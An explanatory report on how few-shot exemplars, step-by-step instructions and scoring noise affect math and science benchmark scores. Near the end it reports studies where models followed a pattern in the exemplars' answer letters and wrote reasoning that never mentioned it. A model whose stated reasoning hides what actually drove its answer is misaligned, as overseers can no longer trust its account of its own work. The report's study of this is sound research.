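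Randomly chosen exemplars served as a further baseline. In most combinations of model and dataset, prompting with eight exemplars scored the same as zero-shot prompting or worse, however the exemplars were chosen. Changing the number of exemplars on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B didn't alter this. Complexity-based selection beat zero-shot on GSM8K with four or six exemplars, but only by about 0.2 points, or three questions. On MATH, nearly every few-shot setting scored below zero-shot.

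Another possibility is that the old exemplars are too easy for new models. A solution that subtracts 15 trees from 21 probably can't teach much to a model that solves competition problems. Cheng and colleagues therefore took exemplars from two stronger models, up to four from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and up to eight from Qwen2.5-Max. R1's solutions are much longer. In one, Kalinda places 4 pieces of a 360-piece puzzle per minute and her mother places half as many. The solution calculates each person's rate, rechecks the meaning of "half as many", and then adds the two rates to get an answer of one hour.

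Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion weights did not pick up habits like this rereading, which the better exemplars were hoped to teach. Those exemplars generally beat the traditional eight, and in a few settings they beat zero-shot, such as when the 72B model saw six Qwen2.5-Max exemplars before the MATH questions. Usually, though, they only recovered the accuracy lost with the traditional exemplars. Truncation doesn't explain the result, because a separate count found at most two cut-off responses in any setting.

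In the last of these experiments, Cheng and colleagues replaced half the tokens in the exemplars with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word. Accuracy barely changed in most settings, and on Qwen2.5-72B the half-masked exemplars sometimes did slightly better than the intact ones. In 2022, by contrast, exemplars with irrelevant reasoning pushed text-davinci-002 below its score with answers-only exemplars. The new results are much more like Flan-PaLM's, except that an instruction now gets the model to write out its steps.

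### Equal scores and different answers

Cheng and colleagues infer from these results that strong models tend to ignore the exemplars. The experiments support a narrower claim, that the content of the exemplars has little effect on accuracy. A model could use its exemplars in ways that help on some questions and hurt on about as many others, leaving its overall accuracy the same.

In the paper's appendix, LLaMA3.1-8B missed 91 GSM8K questions both with zero-shot prompting and with eight exemplars, 92 only with zero-shot prompting, and 91 only with the exemplars. It made 183 errors in total with zero-shot prompting and 182 with the exemplars, a difference of 0.08 percentage points. But with either prompt, the model correctly answered about half of the questions it missed with the other.

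These counts come from diagrams that compare the zero-shot and eight-exemplar prompts with a third prompt, which uses either four exemplars or exemplars chosen for complexity. A question that the model missed with zero-shot and with the third prompt, but not with eight exemplars, is counted separately from those missed with zero-shot alone. If 92 and 91 count only the questions missed with a single prompt, they are minimums, and the zero-shot and eight-exemplar prompts disagreed on more than 183 questions. Cheng and colleagues describe the gap as one question, but that follows only if the counts cover just these two prompts.

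It's also unclear how much of the disagreement the exemplars caused. Rerunning the same prompt can't measure this, because greedy decoding gives nearly the same output each time. But chance alone could produce a lot of disagreement. Suppose the model always solves 953 of the 1,319 questions and has an even chance on each of the other 366. Two independent runs of one prompt would then, on average, share 91.5 errors, with another 91.5 only in the first run and 91.5 only in the second. This is almost exactly the pattern that Cheng and colleagues found. Real questions aren't divided so neatly into certain and fifty-fifty, and a real rerun would probably disagree less. Still, the overlap doesn't show the "inherent bias" that Cheng and colleagues describe, because random scatter would look the same as exemplars pushing the model's answers in a particular direction.

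The same counts give a rough estimate of the noise. If each of the 183 disagreements could have gone either way, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √183, or about 13.5 questions, which is one percentage point. A gap of less than two points between prompts on this model therefore means very little. Cheng and colleagues attribute LLaMA3.1-8B's small gains from exemplars to variance. But they ran each setting once and report no standard deviations, on the grounds that greedy decoding always gives the same output. Greedy decoding removes sampling randomness, but scores can still vary with the choice of exemplars and wording, so the narrow wins for zero-shot could also be due to chance. The safest reading is that exemplars made no detectable difference on GSM8K for most of these models. The losses on MATH are more convincing because they appear in nearly every setting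 and the test is larger.

Cheng and colleagues also offer attention maps as evidence that models ignore exemplars. Attention weights measure how much the model draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. The main map shows one attention head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B on one randomly chosen GSM8K question. In it, the solution tokens give little weight to the exemplars and much more to the instruction and the question. The appendix adds the other heads and layers and a map for MATH, but all the maps come from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

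This is weak support, and the noise tests are much better evidence. The maps come from a single model, and they color each token separately, which can hide the exemplars' combined weight. If 1,000 exemplar tokens each had a weight of 0.0001, every one of them would look faint, but together they would receive a tenth of the attention. Exemplars can also affect the solution indirectly, because they come before the test question. The model can draw on them while it processes the question, then draw on the question while it writes the solution.

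### Models that still gain

The weaker models in the study did benefit from exemplars. With eight exemplars and the corrected script, accuracy rose significantly for LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B, two older models, and for LLaMA3.2-1B, which is recent but very small. The slightly stronger small models LLaMA3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B did best with no exemplars.

In 2022, exemplars with reasoning helped the largest models and slightly hurt the smallest. That pattern has roughly reversed, probably because a model in 2022 had to be large to imitate a chain of thought at all, whereas today even a 1-billion-weight model has been trained on many worked solutions. Strong models no longer need the exemplars, but weak ones still benefit from them.

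Some of the weak models' gain could still come from formatting. Cheng and colleagues argue that it must come from better reasoning, since the corrected script had removed the formatting problem. But that script looks for a box, and a weak model may omit the box unless an exemplar includes one.

Pushkin and colleagues show that the gain from exemplars also depends on the prompt they are compared with. They used instruction-tuned versions of Mathstral-7B, which Mistral tuned for math, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Mathstral is not a reasoning model in the current sense, though they call it "reasoning-specialized". These are the GSM8K scores, with the eight exemplars from the training set scored by asking the model for its answer.

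| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question alone | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Eight exemplars from the training set | 73.0% | 86.4% | 79.8% |
| Eight exemplars that the model wrote itself | 85.5% | 91.5% | 82.0% |

The training-set exemplars raised Llama's score by 12.5 points over the bare question, but a one-sentence instruction raised it by 14. Pushkin and colleagues illustrate the reason with a problem about mixing 9 liters of orange drink, two-thirds water, with 15 liters of pineapple drink, three-fifths water. The mixture contains 6 + 9 = 15 liters of water. Given only the question, Llama opened with "16 liters", reached 15 in its working, and then kept going until it returned to 16. A model that answers before reasoning needs a signal to reason first, which either an exemplar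 or an instruction can provide.

Mathstral already reasoned in the right order, and its score fell 11 points when exemplars were added. Most of this loss came from the style of the human-written GSM8K solutions, which differ from the way Mathstral normally works. The researchers also had each model solve the training questions after "Let's think step by step", kept the solutions with correct answers, and used those as exemplars. With these, Mathstral scored 85.5%, close to its zero-shot result. The bias from exemplar wording affected an official score too. Mistral had reported 77.1% for the model from a few-shot test, 9 points below what Pushkin and colleagues got with no exemplars.

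The case against exemplars is weaker for Qwen than the paper's summary suggests. Pushkin and colleagues write that Qwen scored at most 83.4% with training-set exemplars, compared with 88.6% for the question alone. But their results also include a score of 87.6% with four exemplars and more forgiving answer extraction, one point below the question alone. Self-written exemplars improved on the step-by-step sentence by at most 0.7 points for Qwen and by more for Llama, which reached 84.4% with 16 exemplars. With four, Llama did no better than with the sentence alone, so its gain depends mostly on the 16-exemplar setting.

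### An apparent counterexample

One set of results from 2026 seems to contradict this. Munjal and colleagues compared zero-shot CoT with eight exemplars on GSM8K and found gains of up to 33 points for instruction-tuned models. They measured pass@20, which counts a question as solved if at least one of 20 attempts is right.

| Model | Instruction-tuned, zero-shot | Instruction-tuned, 8-shot | Base, zero-shot | Base, 8-shot |
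| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 84.8% | 85.8% | 86.5% | 83.3% |
| SmolLM-3B | 72.0% | 90.1% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Llama-3B | 61.9% | 81.3% | 56.7% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9% | 96.1% | 97.7% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.0% | 97.4% | 97.7% | 96.2% |
| Llama3-70B | 58.2% | 91.5% | 90.8% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69.9% | 95.8% | 96.6% | 97.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.6% | 95.8% | 98.9% | 97.9% |

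Munjal and colleagues read this as a sign that instruction tuning makes models dependent on exemplars. But the tuned models' zero-shot scores are hard to take as a measure of math ability. Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion weights, scored 17 points below a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, yet solved 94.2% of the much harder MATH-500 problems in the same study.

The output format is a much more likely cause. The instruction-tuned models were prompted to write their reasoning and answer as fields in JSON, a strict data format, and a program repaired any malformed output and extracted the answer. The base models could write freely, and a small language model extracted their answers. Exemplars probably helped the tuned models produce output the program could use, as they did for Qwen with the hash signs.

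The base-model results are more informative here because they were scored the same way with and without exemplars. Munjal and colleagues conclude that base models benefit from exemplars too, but on GSM8K the scores rose for four of the eight models and fell for the other four. The 3-billion-weight Llama model gained the most, 17 points, while all three Qwen3 models scored lower. Part of the reason may be that pass@20 is lenient. A model with a 10% chance of solving a question on each try will solve it at least once in 20 tries 88% of the time, so a high zero-shot score doesn't mean that a base model answers reliably without exemplars.

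### Base models and the length of the exemplars

Exemplars are still the usual way to test base models on math, and the length of their reasoning affects scores. For its technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex varied the length of the reasoning in the exemplars for MATH-500 and tested several base models, its own and other companies'. The effect differed between models, but scores generally rose as the reasoning got longer. For its published comparison, Yandex used five exemplars with extended reasoning, and its own model scored 91.1%, compared with 60.2% for the base version of GLM-4.5-Air.

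This result supports long solutions in the 2022 disagreement about whether long or short ones make better exemplars, at least for base models on problems of MATH's difficulty. Cheng and colleagues found no comparable benefit when they gave R1's long solutions to instruction-tuned models. The difference makes sense if exemplars mainly set the form of the output. A base model bases the length of its answer on the text before it, so longer exemplars lead it to write longer solutions. An instruction-tuned model already has a usual answer length, and the instruction to reason step by step is enough to produce it.

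By the same mechanism, exemplars can limit how long the model reasons on harder problems, according to Yandex. Exemplars with one-page solutions are a bad match for problems that need several pages of work. Yandex therefore gave no exemplars on competition problems such as those of the AIME, an American high school contest, and let the model decide how much to write. Base models without exemplars often make formatting errors and vary a lot between attempts, so Yandex scored these tests with pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, for k up to 32. Its model scored 96.7% on the 2026 AIME with 32 attempts. A model with only a 10% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt would get about the same score.

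Yandex's report does not directly test on math the claim that exemplars keep reasoning short. The closest comparison is on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, for which the report includes single-attempt scores with one exemplar and with none.

| Base model | One exemplar | No exemplars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yandex's AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 50.5% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 50.4% | 34.7% |

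The two columns also differ in sampling temperature (0 with the exemplar and 1.0 without), so the exemplar isn't the only possible cause. But the three models were nearly tied with an exemplar, and their scores spanned 26 points without one. Removing it raised the score of Yandex's model by 10 points and lowered Nemotron's by 16.

Pretraining probably explains a lot of this. The last stage of training for Yandex's model used 280 billion tokens aimed at reasoning and tool use, so the model had seen a lot of long reasoning before it was tested. It is a base model, not tuned to follow requests, but it may start a long chain of thought without being prompted to. Other base models don't do this. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base scored 80.7% on MATH-500 with exemplars, but on the harder tests without them its scores stayed close to zero in every setting Yandex tried.

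## What do examples and step-by-step instructions do to GPQA scores?

Few-shot examples have usually raised GPQA scores by a few percentage points, more than Cheng and colleagues found for strong models on GSM8K. But GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, and a score can change by a few points even with the same prompt. In some studies, telling the model to reason step by step raised scores much more, mainly because the comparison prompt told it not to reason.

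### The five solved questions

Vals AI's *GPQA Benchmark*, an earlier leaderboard from the spring of 2025, shows a complete few-shot prompt. Vals AI reproduced the prompts from the original GPQA paper as closely as it could. Every test question follows the same five examples, rather than ones retrieved for their similarity to it.

| Exemplar | Subject | Length of reasoning (words, approximate) | Correct answer |
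| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of a population that carries a recessive cancer allele without developing the cancer | genetics | 110 | D |
| Number of equivalence points when permanganate is added to dissolved iron | chemistry | 150 | A |
| Energy and degeneracy of the third excited state of a three-dimensional oscillator | physics | 55 | B |
| What a chemist means by compounds that are "on top of each other" | chemistry | 30 | A |
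| Which mitochondrial protein a father is least likely to pass on | genetics | 125 | C |

The answers, in order, are D, A, B, A and C. All four letters appear and no letter comes twice in a row, so the model has no obvious pattern to continue.

The five solutions total fewer than 500 words, while Claude Opus 4.5 used about 2,000 tokens per GPQA question even with its thinking mode off. The example about the chemists contains almost no reasoning, because anyone who knows that the phrase refers to overlapping spots in chromatography, a method for separating compounds, already has the answer.

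The five exemplars are also a bit untidy. Two put the word "Choices:" before the options and three don't, and the mitochondria solution opens with "The colleague should know", though the question mentions no colleague. The titration solution gives its answer in the third sentence, before explaining the chemistry. LaMDA gained nothing in 2022 from exemplars that all put the answer before the reasoning, but only one of these five does.

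Both of Vals AI's prompts ask for reasoning, so the comparison measures what examples add to a chain-of-thought instruction, as in Cheng and colleagues' GSM8K experiments. The prompts also word that instruction differently, so the examples aren't quite the only difference.

### A mistake in the titration exemplar

In the second exemplar, a chemist dissolves 0.056 g of iron in 10 mL of hydrobromic acid (0.1 M, or 0.1 mol per liter) and then adds potassium permanganate solution (0.02 M). The question asks for the number of equivalence points, where the permanganate has exactly used up one of the substances in the beaker. The exemplar's answer is two, at 25 mL and 35 mL.

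The first number is wrong. The following check is an independent calculation and does not come from Vals AI or any of the studies discussed here. Iron has a molar mass of about 56 g, so 0.056 g is 0.001 mol. Each permanganate ion reacts with five iron ions:

0.001 mol ÷ 5 = 0.0002 mol of permanganate

0.0002 mol ÷ 0.02 mol per liter = 0.01 L = 10 mL

The exemplar states the correct 1:5 ratio but gives 25 mL without showing any arithmetic. It then correctly adds 10 mL for the 0.001 mol of bromide in the beaker, which reacts in the same ratio. The two points should therefore be at 10 mL and 20 mL, but none of the four options gives those values.

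The question has a second problem. Dissolving 0.001 mol of iron takes 0.002 mol of acid, and the beaker contains only half that, so some of the iron would never dissolve.

The prompt is meant to show expert reasoning, but one of its five solutions gives a number that doesn't follow from its own figures. No known study shows that this error changed any model's score, and earlier evidence suggests that it did little harm. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that exemplars with invalid steps kept most of their benefit. Cheng and colleagues found that even replacing every word in the exemplars barely affected newer instruction-tuned models.

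### Vals AI's comparison

Vals AI reports that few-shot prompting beat zero-shot prompting for most models, by about 2 to 5 points on average. It names o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, as the exception, which scored 74.2% with the examples and 75.8% without them.

On 198 questions, those scores are 147 and 150 correct answers. The standard error of a score near 75% is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 198) ≈ 0.031,

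or 3.1 points, which is twice the gap between the two prompts. This overstates the uncertainty a little, because both prompts used the same questions. But if they disagreed on just 20 of them, each a coin toss, the difference would still have a standard deviation of √20 questions, or 2.3 points. So the result for o3-mini says almost nothing about whether the exemplars helped or hurt.

OpenAI got 74.9% for the same model with its own zero-shot prompt, which is between Vals AI's two scores. It also tested o3-mini at different reasoning efforts, a setting that controls how long the model thinks, and got 67.6% at low effort and 77.2% at high effort. That 9.6-point difference is about six times the gap between Vals AI's two prompts.

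The average gain of 2 to 5 points is better evidence than any single pair of scores, because averaging across models cancels some of the noise. Some remains because every model answered the same 198 questions after the same five exemplars. Vals AI doesn't mention repeat runs. The leaderboard ranked models by the average of their two scores, so an unusually high score with exemplars made up only half of a model's result.

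### How much a GPQA score moves by itself

The standard error of 3.1 points describes how much a score might change if the test had drawn other questions of the same kind. Scores also change when the same model answers the same questions again, and the tests of Olmo 3 put the standard deviation of that change at 1.48 points. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the book that goes with Lambert's lecture, describes this figure as an average of the models' individual standard deviations.

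If the team used the 198-question Diamond set, the standard deviation of 1.48 points is about 2.9 questions. That spread would arise if the model always gave the same result on 164 questions and had an even chance of getting each of the other 34 right. Even with identical prompts, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 1.48 × √2, or 2.1 points, which is at the lower end of the gain Vals AI reports from adding examples.

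Repeating the test reduces this kind of noise. If σ is the spread between runs and an evaluator averages *k* runs for each prompt, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/*k*). With σ at 1.48 points, that gives 0.7 points for 10 runs and 0.3 for 64. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, found roughly this in practice. They averaged 64 runs on GPQA Diamond for each of four reasoning models, distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, then did it all again with the same settings. The two averages differed by 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1 points. (Changing the order of the options or the position of the correct answer moved the scores by more than 5 points in most cases.)

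Few published comparisons of prompts are this careful. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that 8 to 32 runs is typical. It also lists the GPQA prompts in four popular evaluation libraries, which all differ. One ends with "Let's think step by step", another has a longer instruction to reason step by step, and the other two have no instruction to reason. None includes examples. The default temperature is 0 in one library, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the fourth.

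Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. These differences were too small to be statistically significant on 198 questions, and scores varied in the same range when it kept the set-up fixed. It concluded that the prompt usually matters little for current reasoning models on a simple test like this one. The company that hosts an open model can matter more, since some hosts cut off long responses or return empty ones.

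Averaging more runs doesn't remove the effect of which questions are in the benchmark. *VeRA* (2026) turned the 198 Diamond questions into 871 variants and tested 16 recent models on both sets, averaging five runs. The mean score was almost the same, 79.3% on the originals and 79.4% on the variants, but individual models' scores changed by 1.2 points on average, and Kimi K2 Thinking rose from 79.9% to 83.4%. So a gain of two or three points from few-shot examples is about as large as the change some models show when the questions are slightly different.

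### Claude 3 and GPT-4 with and without exemplars

Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the technical report on three instruction-tuned models, has the most careful comparison of zero-shot and few-shot prompts on GPQA. Anthropic found that scores had "very high variance" at a temperature of 1, so it averaged ten runs on the Diamond set and shuffled the answer options in each run. The report also gives scores on the larger Main and Extended sets and copies the results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from the original GPQA paper. Every prompt asked for a chain of thought, and the few-shot prompts had five examples.

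| Model | Diamond, no exemplars | Diamond, five exemplars | Gain on Diamond (points) | Gain on Main (points) | Gain on Extended (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50.4% | 53.3% | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.4% | 42.9% | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.3% | 36.4% | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 | 35.7% | 38.8% | 3.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 28.1% | 29.6% | 1.5 | −0.9 | −0.2 |

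On Diamond, all five models gained between 1.5 and 3.1 points. Ten runs per prompt should keep the noise in the difference to about one point, even if these models' scores varied more from run to run than Olmo 3's. So the examples probably helped the Claude models on these 198 questions.

The gains nearly disappear on the larger sets. The Main set has 448 questions, made up of all the Diamond questions and 250 others. Without examples, Claude 3 Opus got 49.1% of Main right, or about 220 questions, of which about 100 were in Diamond. With examples it got about 225 right, of which 106 were in Diamond. Its total on the other 250 questions therefore went from about 120 to about 119. The same subtraction gives small losses on those questions for the other four models, from 0.3 points for Claude 3 Haiku to 2.8 for GPT-3.5. These estimates are rough because Anthropic may have run the sets separately.

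The usual explanations of why exemplars help do not easily explain this. If exemplars taught the model to write its answer in a form the scoring program recognizes, they should help equally on all the questions. The same is true if they taught it to reason better, unless the Diamond questions need a different kind of reasoning. Part of the gain could also be due to chance in which questions ended up in the subset. The five models agree, but they all answered the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

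Taking a majority vote raised Claude 3 Opus from 53.3% to 59.5%, about twice the gain from adding examples. Anthropic asked the model each question 32 times, with five examples in the prompt, and scored only the most common answer.

The effects of exemplars and voting are easy to confuse in later documents. In June 2024, Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* listed 59.4% for the new model with no exemplars and 67.2% with five exemplars and a vote over 32 answers. The 7.8-point gap includes the effects of both. For Claude 3 Opus, exemplars accounted for less than a third of the corresponding 9.1-point gap. By October, Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* reported only the zero-shot CoT score for GPQA, 65.0% for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the same table still had 5-shot results for MMLU.

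### Telling a model to think

In a June 2025 Wharton School study, Meincke and colleagues tested the instruction to reason without giving examples. They compared a "Direct" prompt, which forbids reasoning, with the instruction "Think step by step" and a default prompt with neither instruction, using 25 attempts per question.

The step-by-step instruction improved the average scores of the instruction-tuned models compared with the "Direct" prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 13.5 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 11.7. GPT-4o-mini had the smallest gain, 4.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The instruction also made responses take 35% to 600% longer.

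The results differ for the share of questions a model got right in all 25 attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved on this measure too, by 10.1 points, but GPT-4o showed no significant change. The other instruction-tuned models got significantly worse, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, which fell by 17.2 points.

Reasoning can raise a model's average score while making it less reliable. As an invented example, suppose that without reasoning a model always answers 60 of the 198 questions correctly and gets the other 138 right 10% of the time. Its average is 37%, and it is always right on 30% of the questions. With reasoning, it gets the 60 easy questions right 97% of the time and the others 30% of the time, which raises its average to 50%. But the chance of answering an easy question correctly 25 times in a row is 0.97²⁵, or about 47%, so the model would be right all 25 times on only about 28 questions,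 or 14% of the test.

Meincke and colleagues similarly attribute the losses to variability that leads to errors on questions the model would otherwise get right. A model that writes several hundred words before answering has many more chances to make a mistake than one that immediately chooses a letter.

For the reasoning models, the step-by-step instruction made little difference to average scores, which rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of questions Gemini always got right fell by 13.1 points. Responses took 20% to 80% longer. Telling a reasoning model to answer directly probably just shortens the visible reply, since training has already taught it to reason before replying. If so, the model reasons under either prompt.

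The "Direct" prompt forbids reasoning, so the large gains over it for instruction-tuned models don't show what "think step by step" adds to an ordinary question. The default prompt is a fairer baseline, but unlike the other two prompts, it didn't specify the answer format. Any points a model lost for that reason would look like a benefit of the step-by-step instruction.

### Formatting and politeness

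In an earlier report, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), removing the instruction to end with "The correct answer is" lowered the GPQA Diamond scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both instruction-tuned models. Each model answered every question 100 times per prompt, at temperature zero.

Another experiment compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". On individual questions, the choice changed GPT-4o's accuracy by up to 60 percentage points in either direction, which run-to-run noise can't explain with 100 attempts for each wording. Over the whole test, the differences canceled out.

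This makes small differences between prompts even harder to interpret. Averaging over many runs reduces sampling randomness, but each prompt's arbitrary wording still helps on some questions and hurts on others. Claude 3 Opus's 2.9-point difference comes from comparing one zero-shot prompt with one few-shot prompt, and a different set of five examples might have produced a difference of one point or five. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, tested threats and offers of money and again found large changes on single questions but no significant overall improvement.

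Some of the difference in scores between prompts comes from responses that never reach a usable answer. *D-COT* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small model that can produce long reasoning, on GPQA Diamond with a standard prompt and a custom one, without any further training.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Responses with no answer the program could find | Accuracy with 25% credit for those responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
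| Standard | 43.0% | 30.9% | 50.8% |
| Custom | 45.1% | 24.4% | 51.2% |

The custom prompt appears 2 points better, about the same as the gain usually reported for exemplars. But the scoring program couldn't find an answer in nearly a third of the responses to the standard prompt. The last column gives each missing answer the credit that a random guess would earn on a four-option question, which shrinks the gap to 0.4 points. So most of the advantage came from getting the model to finish with an answer the program could read. An exemplar that ends in "The correct answer is (D)" could produce the same kind of gain, and accuracy alone wouldn't distinguish that from better reasoning.

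### More exemplars

Five exemplars are few compared with the 10 to 100 in the original GPT-3 experiments, and models can now read much longer prompts. In *ReasonCACHE*, Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) tested whether exemplars can teach harder reasoning and found "only modest gains" from ordinary few-shot prompting, especially on tasks that need long reasoning. They used the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on GPQA Diamond. On GSM8K, with the older Llama 2, adding more exemplars eventually lowered accuracy. They attribute this to the model spreading its attention over more text, and cite work on many-shot prompting by Agarwal and colleagues (2024), among others, as evidence that performance levels off or drops as prompts grow.

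Gupta and colleagues replaced text exemplars with trained vectors. When a model reads a prompt, each attention layer stores a set of vectors for every token, and the model looks these up as it writes. Exemplars affect the answer only through these stored vectors, so the researchers trained a small set of them directly on a large collection of solved problems, without changing the model's weights. With these vectors in place of exemplars, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.9% on GPQA Diamond, higher than with text exemplars or after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. That score is 83 of 198 questions, so the exact ranking of the methods is uncertain. The result suggests that a frozen model can use much more information from solved problems than a few written exemplars provide.

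Computing requirements also limit many-shot prompts. Gupta and colleagues put a single long reasoning example at around 10,000 tokens, and the computation needed to read a prompt grows with the square of its length. With fifty such examples, the model would have to process about half a million tokens before starting on a question. Evaluators could use short solutions like those in Vals AI's prompt, but these are much shorter than the reasoning that current models produce on GPQA.

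Examples should matter most for base models, but none of these GPQA comparisons includes one. Yandex tested base models on SuperGPQA, a separate graduate-level test, using five worked examples. Its own model scored 44.3%, and the other five scored between 35.4% and 46.6%. Yandex reported no zero-shot scores for that test, so the results don't show how much the examples affected accuracy.

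## Can the pattern of answers in the examples decide a multiple-choice answer?

On a multiple-choice test such as GPQA, every example in the prompt ends with a letter, so the pattern of those letters can bias the model's answers. Experiments show that this bias can decide an answer, mostly when the model doesn't know the right one. An ordinary benchmark score may not reveal the effect at all.

### A bias that doesn't change the score

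Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. A model can answer 60 of the questions, and it picks A on the other 40 because most of the examples in its prompt had the answer A. If each letter is correct equally often, A is right on about 10 of those 40, so the model scores about 70. A model that picks at random on those 40 would also score about 70.

The two models differ only when the correct answers move:

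| Position of the correct answers | Model that picks A when unsure | Model that guesses when unsure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread evenly over the letters | 70 | 70 |
| Always at A | 100 | 70 |
| Never at A | 60 | 70 |

In general, if a model knows a share *k* of the answers, and a share *s* of the remaining questions have their correct answer at the letter it favors,

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)*s*.

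With a balanced answer key, *s* is one quarter, the same as for random guessing. The gap between the best and worst cases is 1 − *k*, so the bias can change the score more on a hard test. The gap is 40 points here, but only 4 for a model that knows 96% of the answers.

The average over the four possible positions is (100 + 60 + 60 + 60) / 4, which is 70 again. Evaluators who shuffle the options in every run, as Anthropic did for Claude 3, therefore get a fair average, but they can see the bias only by comparing the scores for different positions.

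All this assumes that the exemplars affect only the questions the model can't answer. If they also led it to change answers it knows, its score would fall even with a balanced key. Of the 60 known answers, about 45 are not A. If the model switched to A on 9 of those, its score would drop from 70 to 61.

### Majority and recency

An early study, *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), tested GPT-3, a base model, on tasks whose answers were words, such as judging whether a movie review is positive or negative. Given a few solved examples, the model favored answers that were frequent in the examples (majority-label bias) and answers that appeared near the end of the prompt (recency bias).

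Both effects were large. With four exemplars, changing only their order moved the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-weight GPT-3 from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. When three positive reviews came before one negative review, the model called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, so recency can outweigh the majority. On a fact-completion task with four exemplars, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four exemplar answers, and only 24.7% should have. (Vals AI's five GPQA exemplars include two As and end with a C, so even they aren't perfectly neutral.)

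Zhao and colleagues found that these biases mostly shift the model's probabilities towards certain answers by a similar amount on every question, which makes them possible to correct. Their method, contextual calibration, puts a meaningless input such as "N/A" after the same exemplars and measures how likely the model finds each answer. After one negative and one positive review, the model gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive. The method then picks the answer *a* with the largest value of

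P(*a* | exemplars, question) / P(*a* | exemplars, "N/A").

In an invented example of calibration with answer letters, most of the exemplars have the answer A. When "N/A" replaces the question, the model gives A a probability of 0.40 and B, C and D 0.20 each. For a real question, its probabilities for A to D are 0.35, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.20, so without calibration it answers A. Dividing these by the "N/A" probabilities gives about 0.88, 0.75, 1.5 and 1.0, so the calibrated answer is C.

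Calibration often helped a lot. It raised the accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 61.0% to 85.9% on a news classification task with four exemplars. It needs the probability of each answer immediately after the prompt, so it suits log-likelihood scoring. It's hard to apply when a model writes a chain of thought first, because the probability of the final letter then also depends on the reasoning.

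A model can also prefer certain answer letters when the prompt has no exemplars. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) found that the base model llama-30B was biased against C with no exemplars and toward it with five. Exemplars sometimes reduced the overall preference for certain letters, but they could also replace one preference with another.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether a pattern in the answer letters biases models that reason before answering. They reordered the options in the examples so that the correct answer was always A. Two instruction-tuned models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, then chose A more often and justified it in their written reasoning without mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 points, but that is the largest drop across this test and another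 in which the user suggested an answer, so the letter pattern alone may have had a smaller effect.

Neither study used a math or science benchmark. Zhao and colleagues tested text classification, fact retrieval and information extraction, and Turpin and colleagues used BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks.

### Questions with no right answer

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, tested answer patterns more directly. They describe a multiple-choice protocol as four choices, each of which can introduce a bias:

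- the exemplars, whose answers may form a pattern
- the labels on the options, usually A to D
- the order of the options
- the rule that turns the model's output into one of the options

To separate these biases from knowledge, the researchers built NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 multiple-choice questions made of random words. Each question has 5 to 20 words, and each of its four options has one to six. The researchers marked one option as correct at random. No model can know the answers, so *k* is zero and the score should be close to 25%.

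They gave 13 open models five exemplars and moved the correct answers to the test questions, so that every one was at A in one run, at B in another, and so on. They moved the exemplars' answers to the same position, so a model that simply copied the exemplars' letter would score 100%.

Several models came close. GPT-OSS-20B and Nemotron-Cascade-8B, both reasoning models, averaged just over 95% across the four positions. Nowak and colleagues sort the models into three groups by how they used the pattern:

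- Some referred to it openly. GPT-OSS wrote in its reasoning that the answers to the other questions pointed to a particular choice.
- Some used it without mentioning it. Qwen3-8B averaged 66.7% but didn't discuss the other answers.
- Some used it only a little. Gemma-3-27B, an instruction-tuned model, averaged 44.4%.

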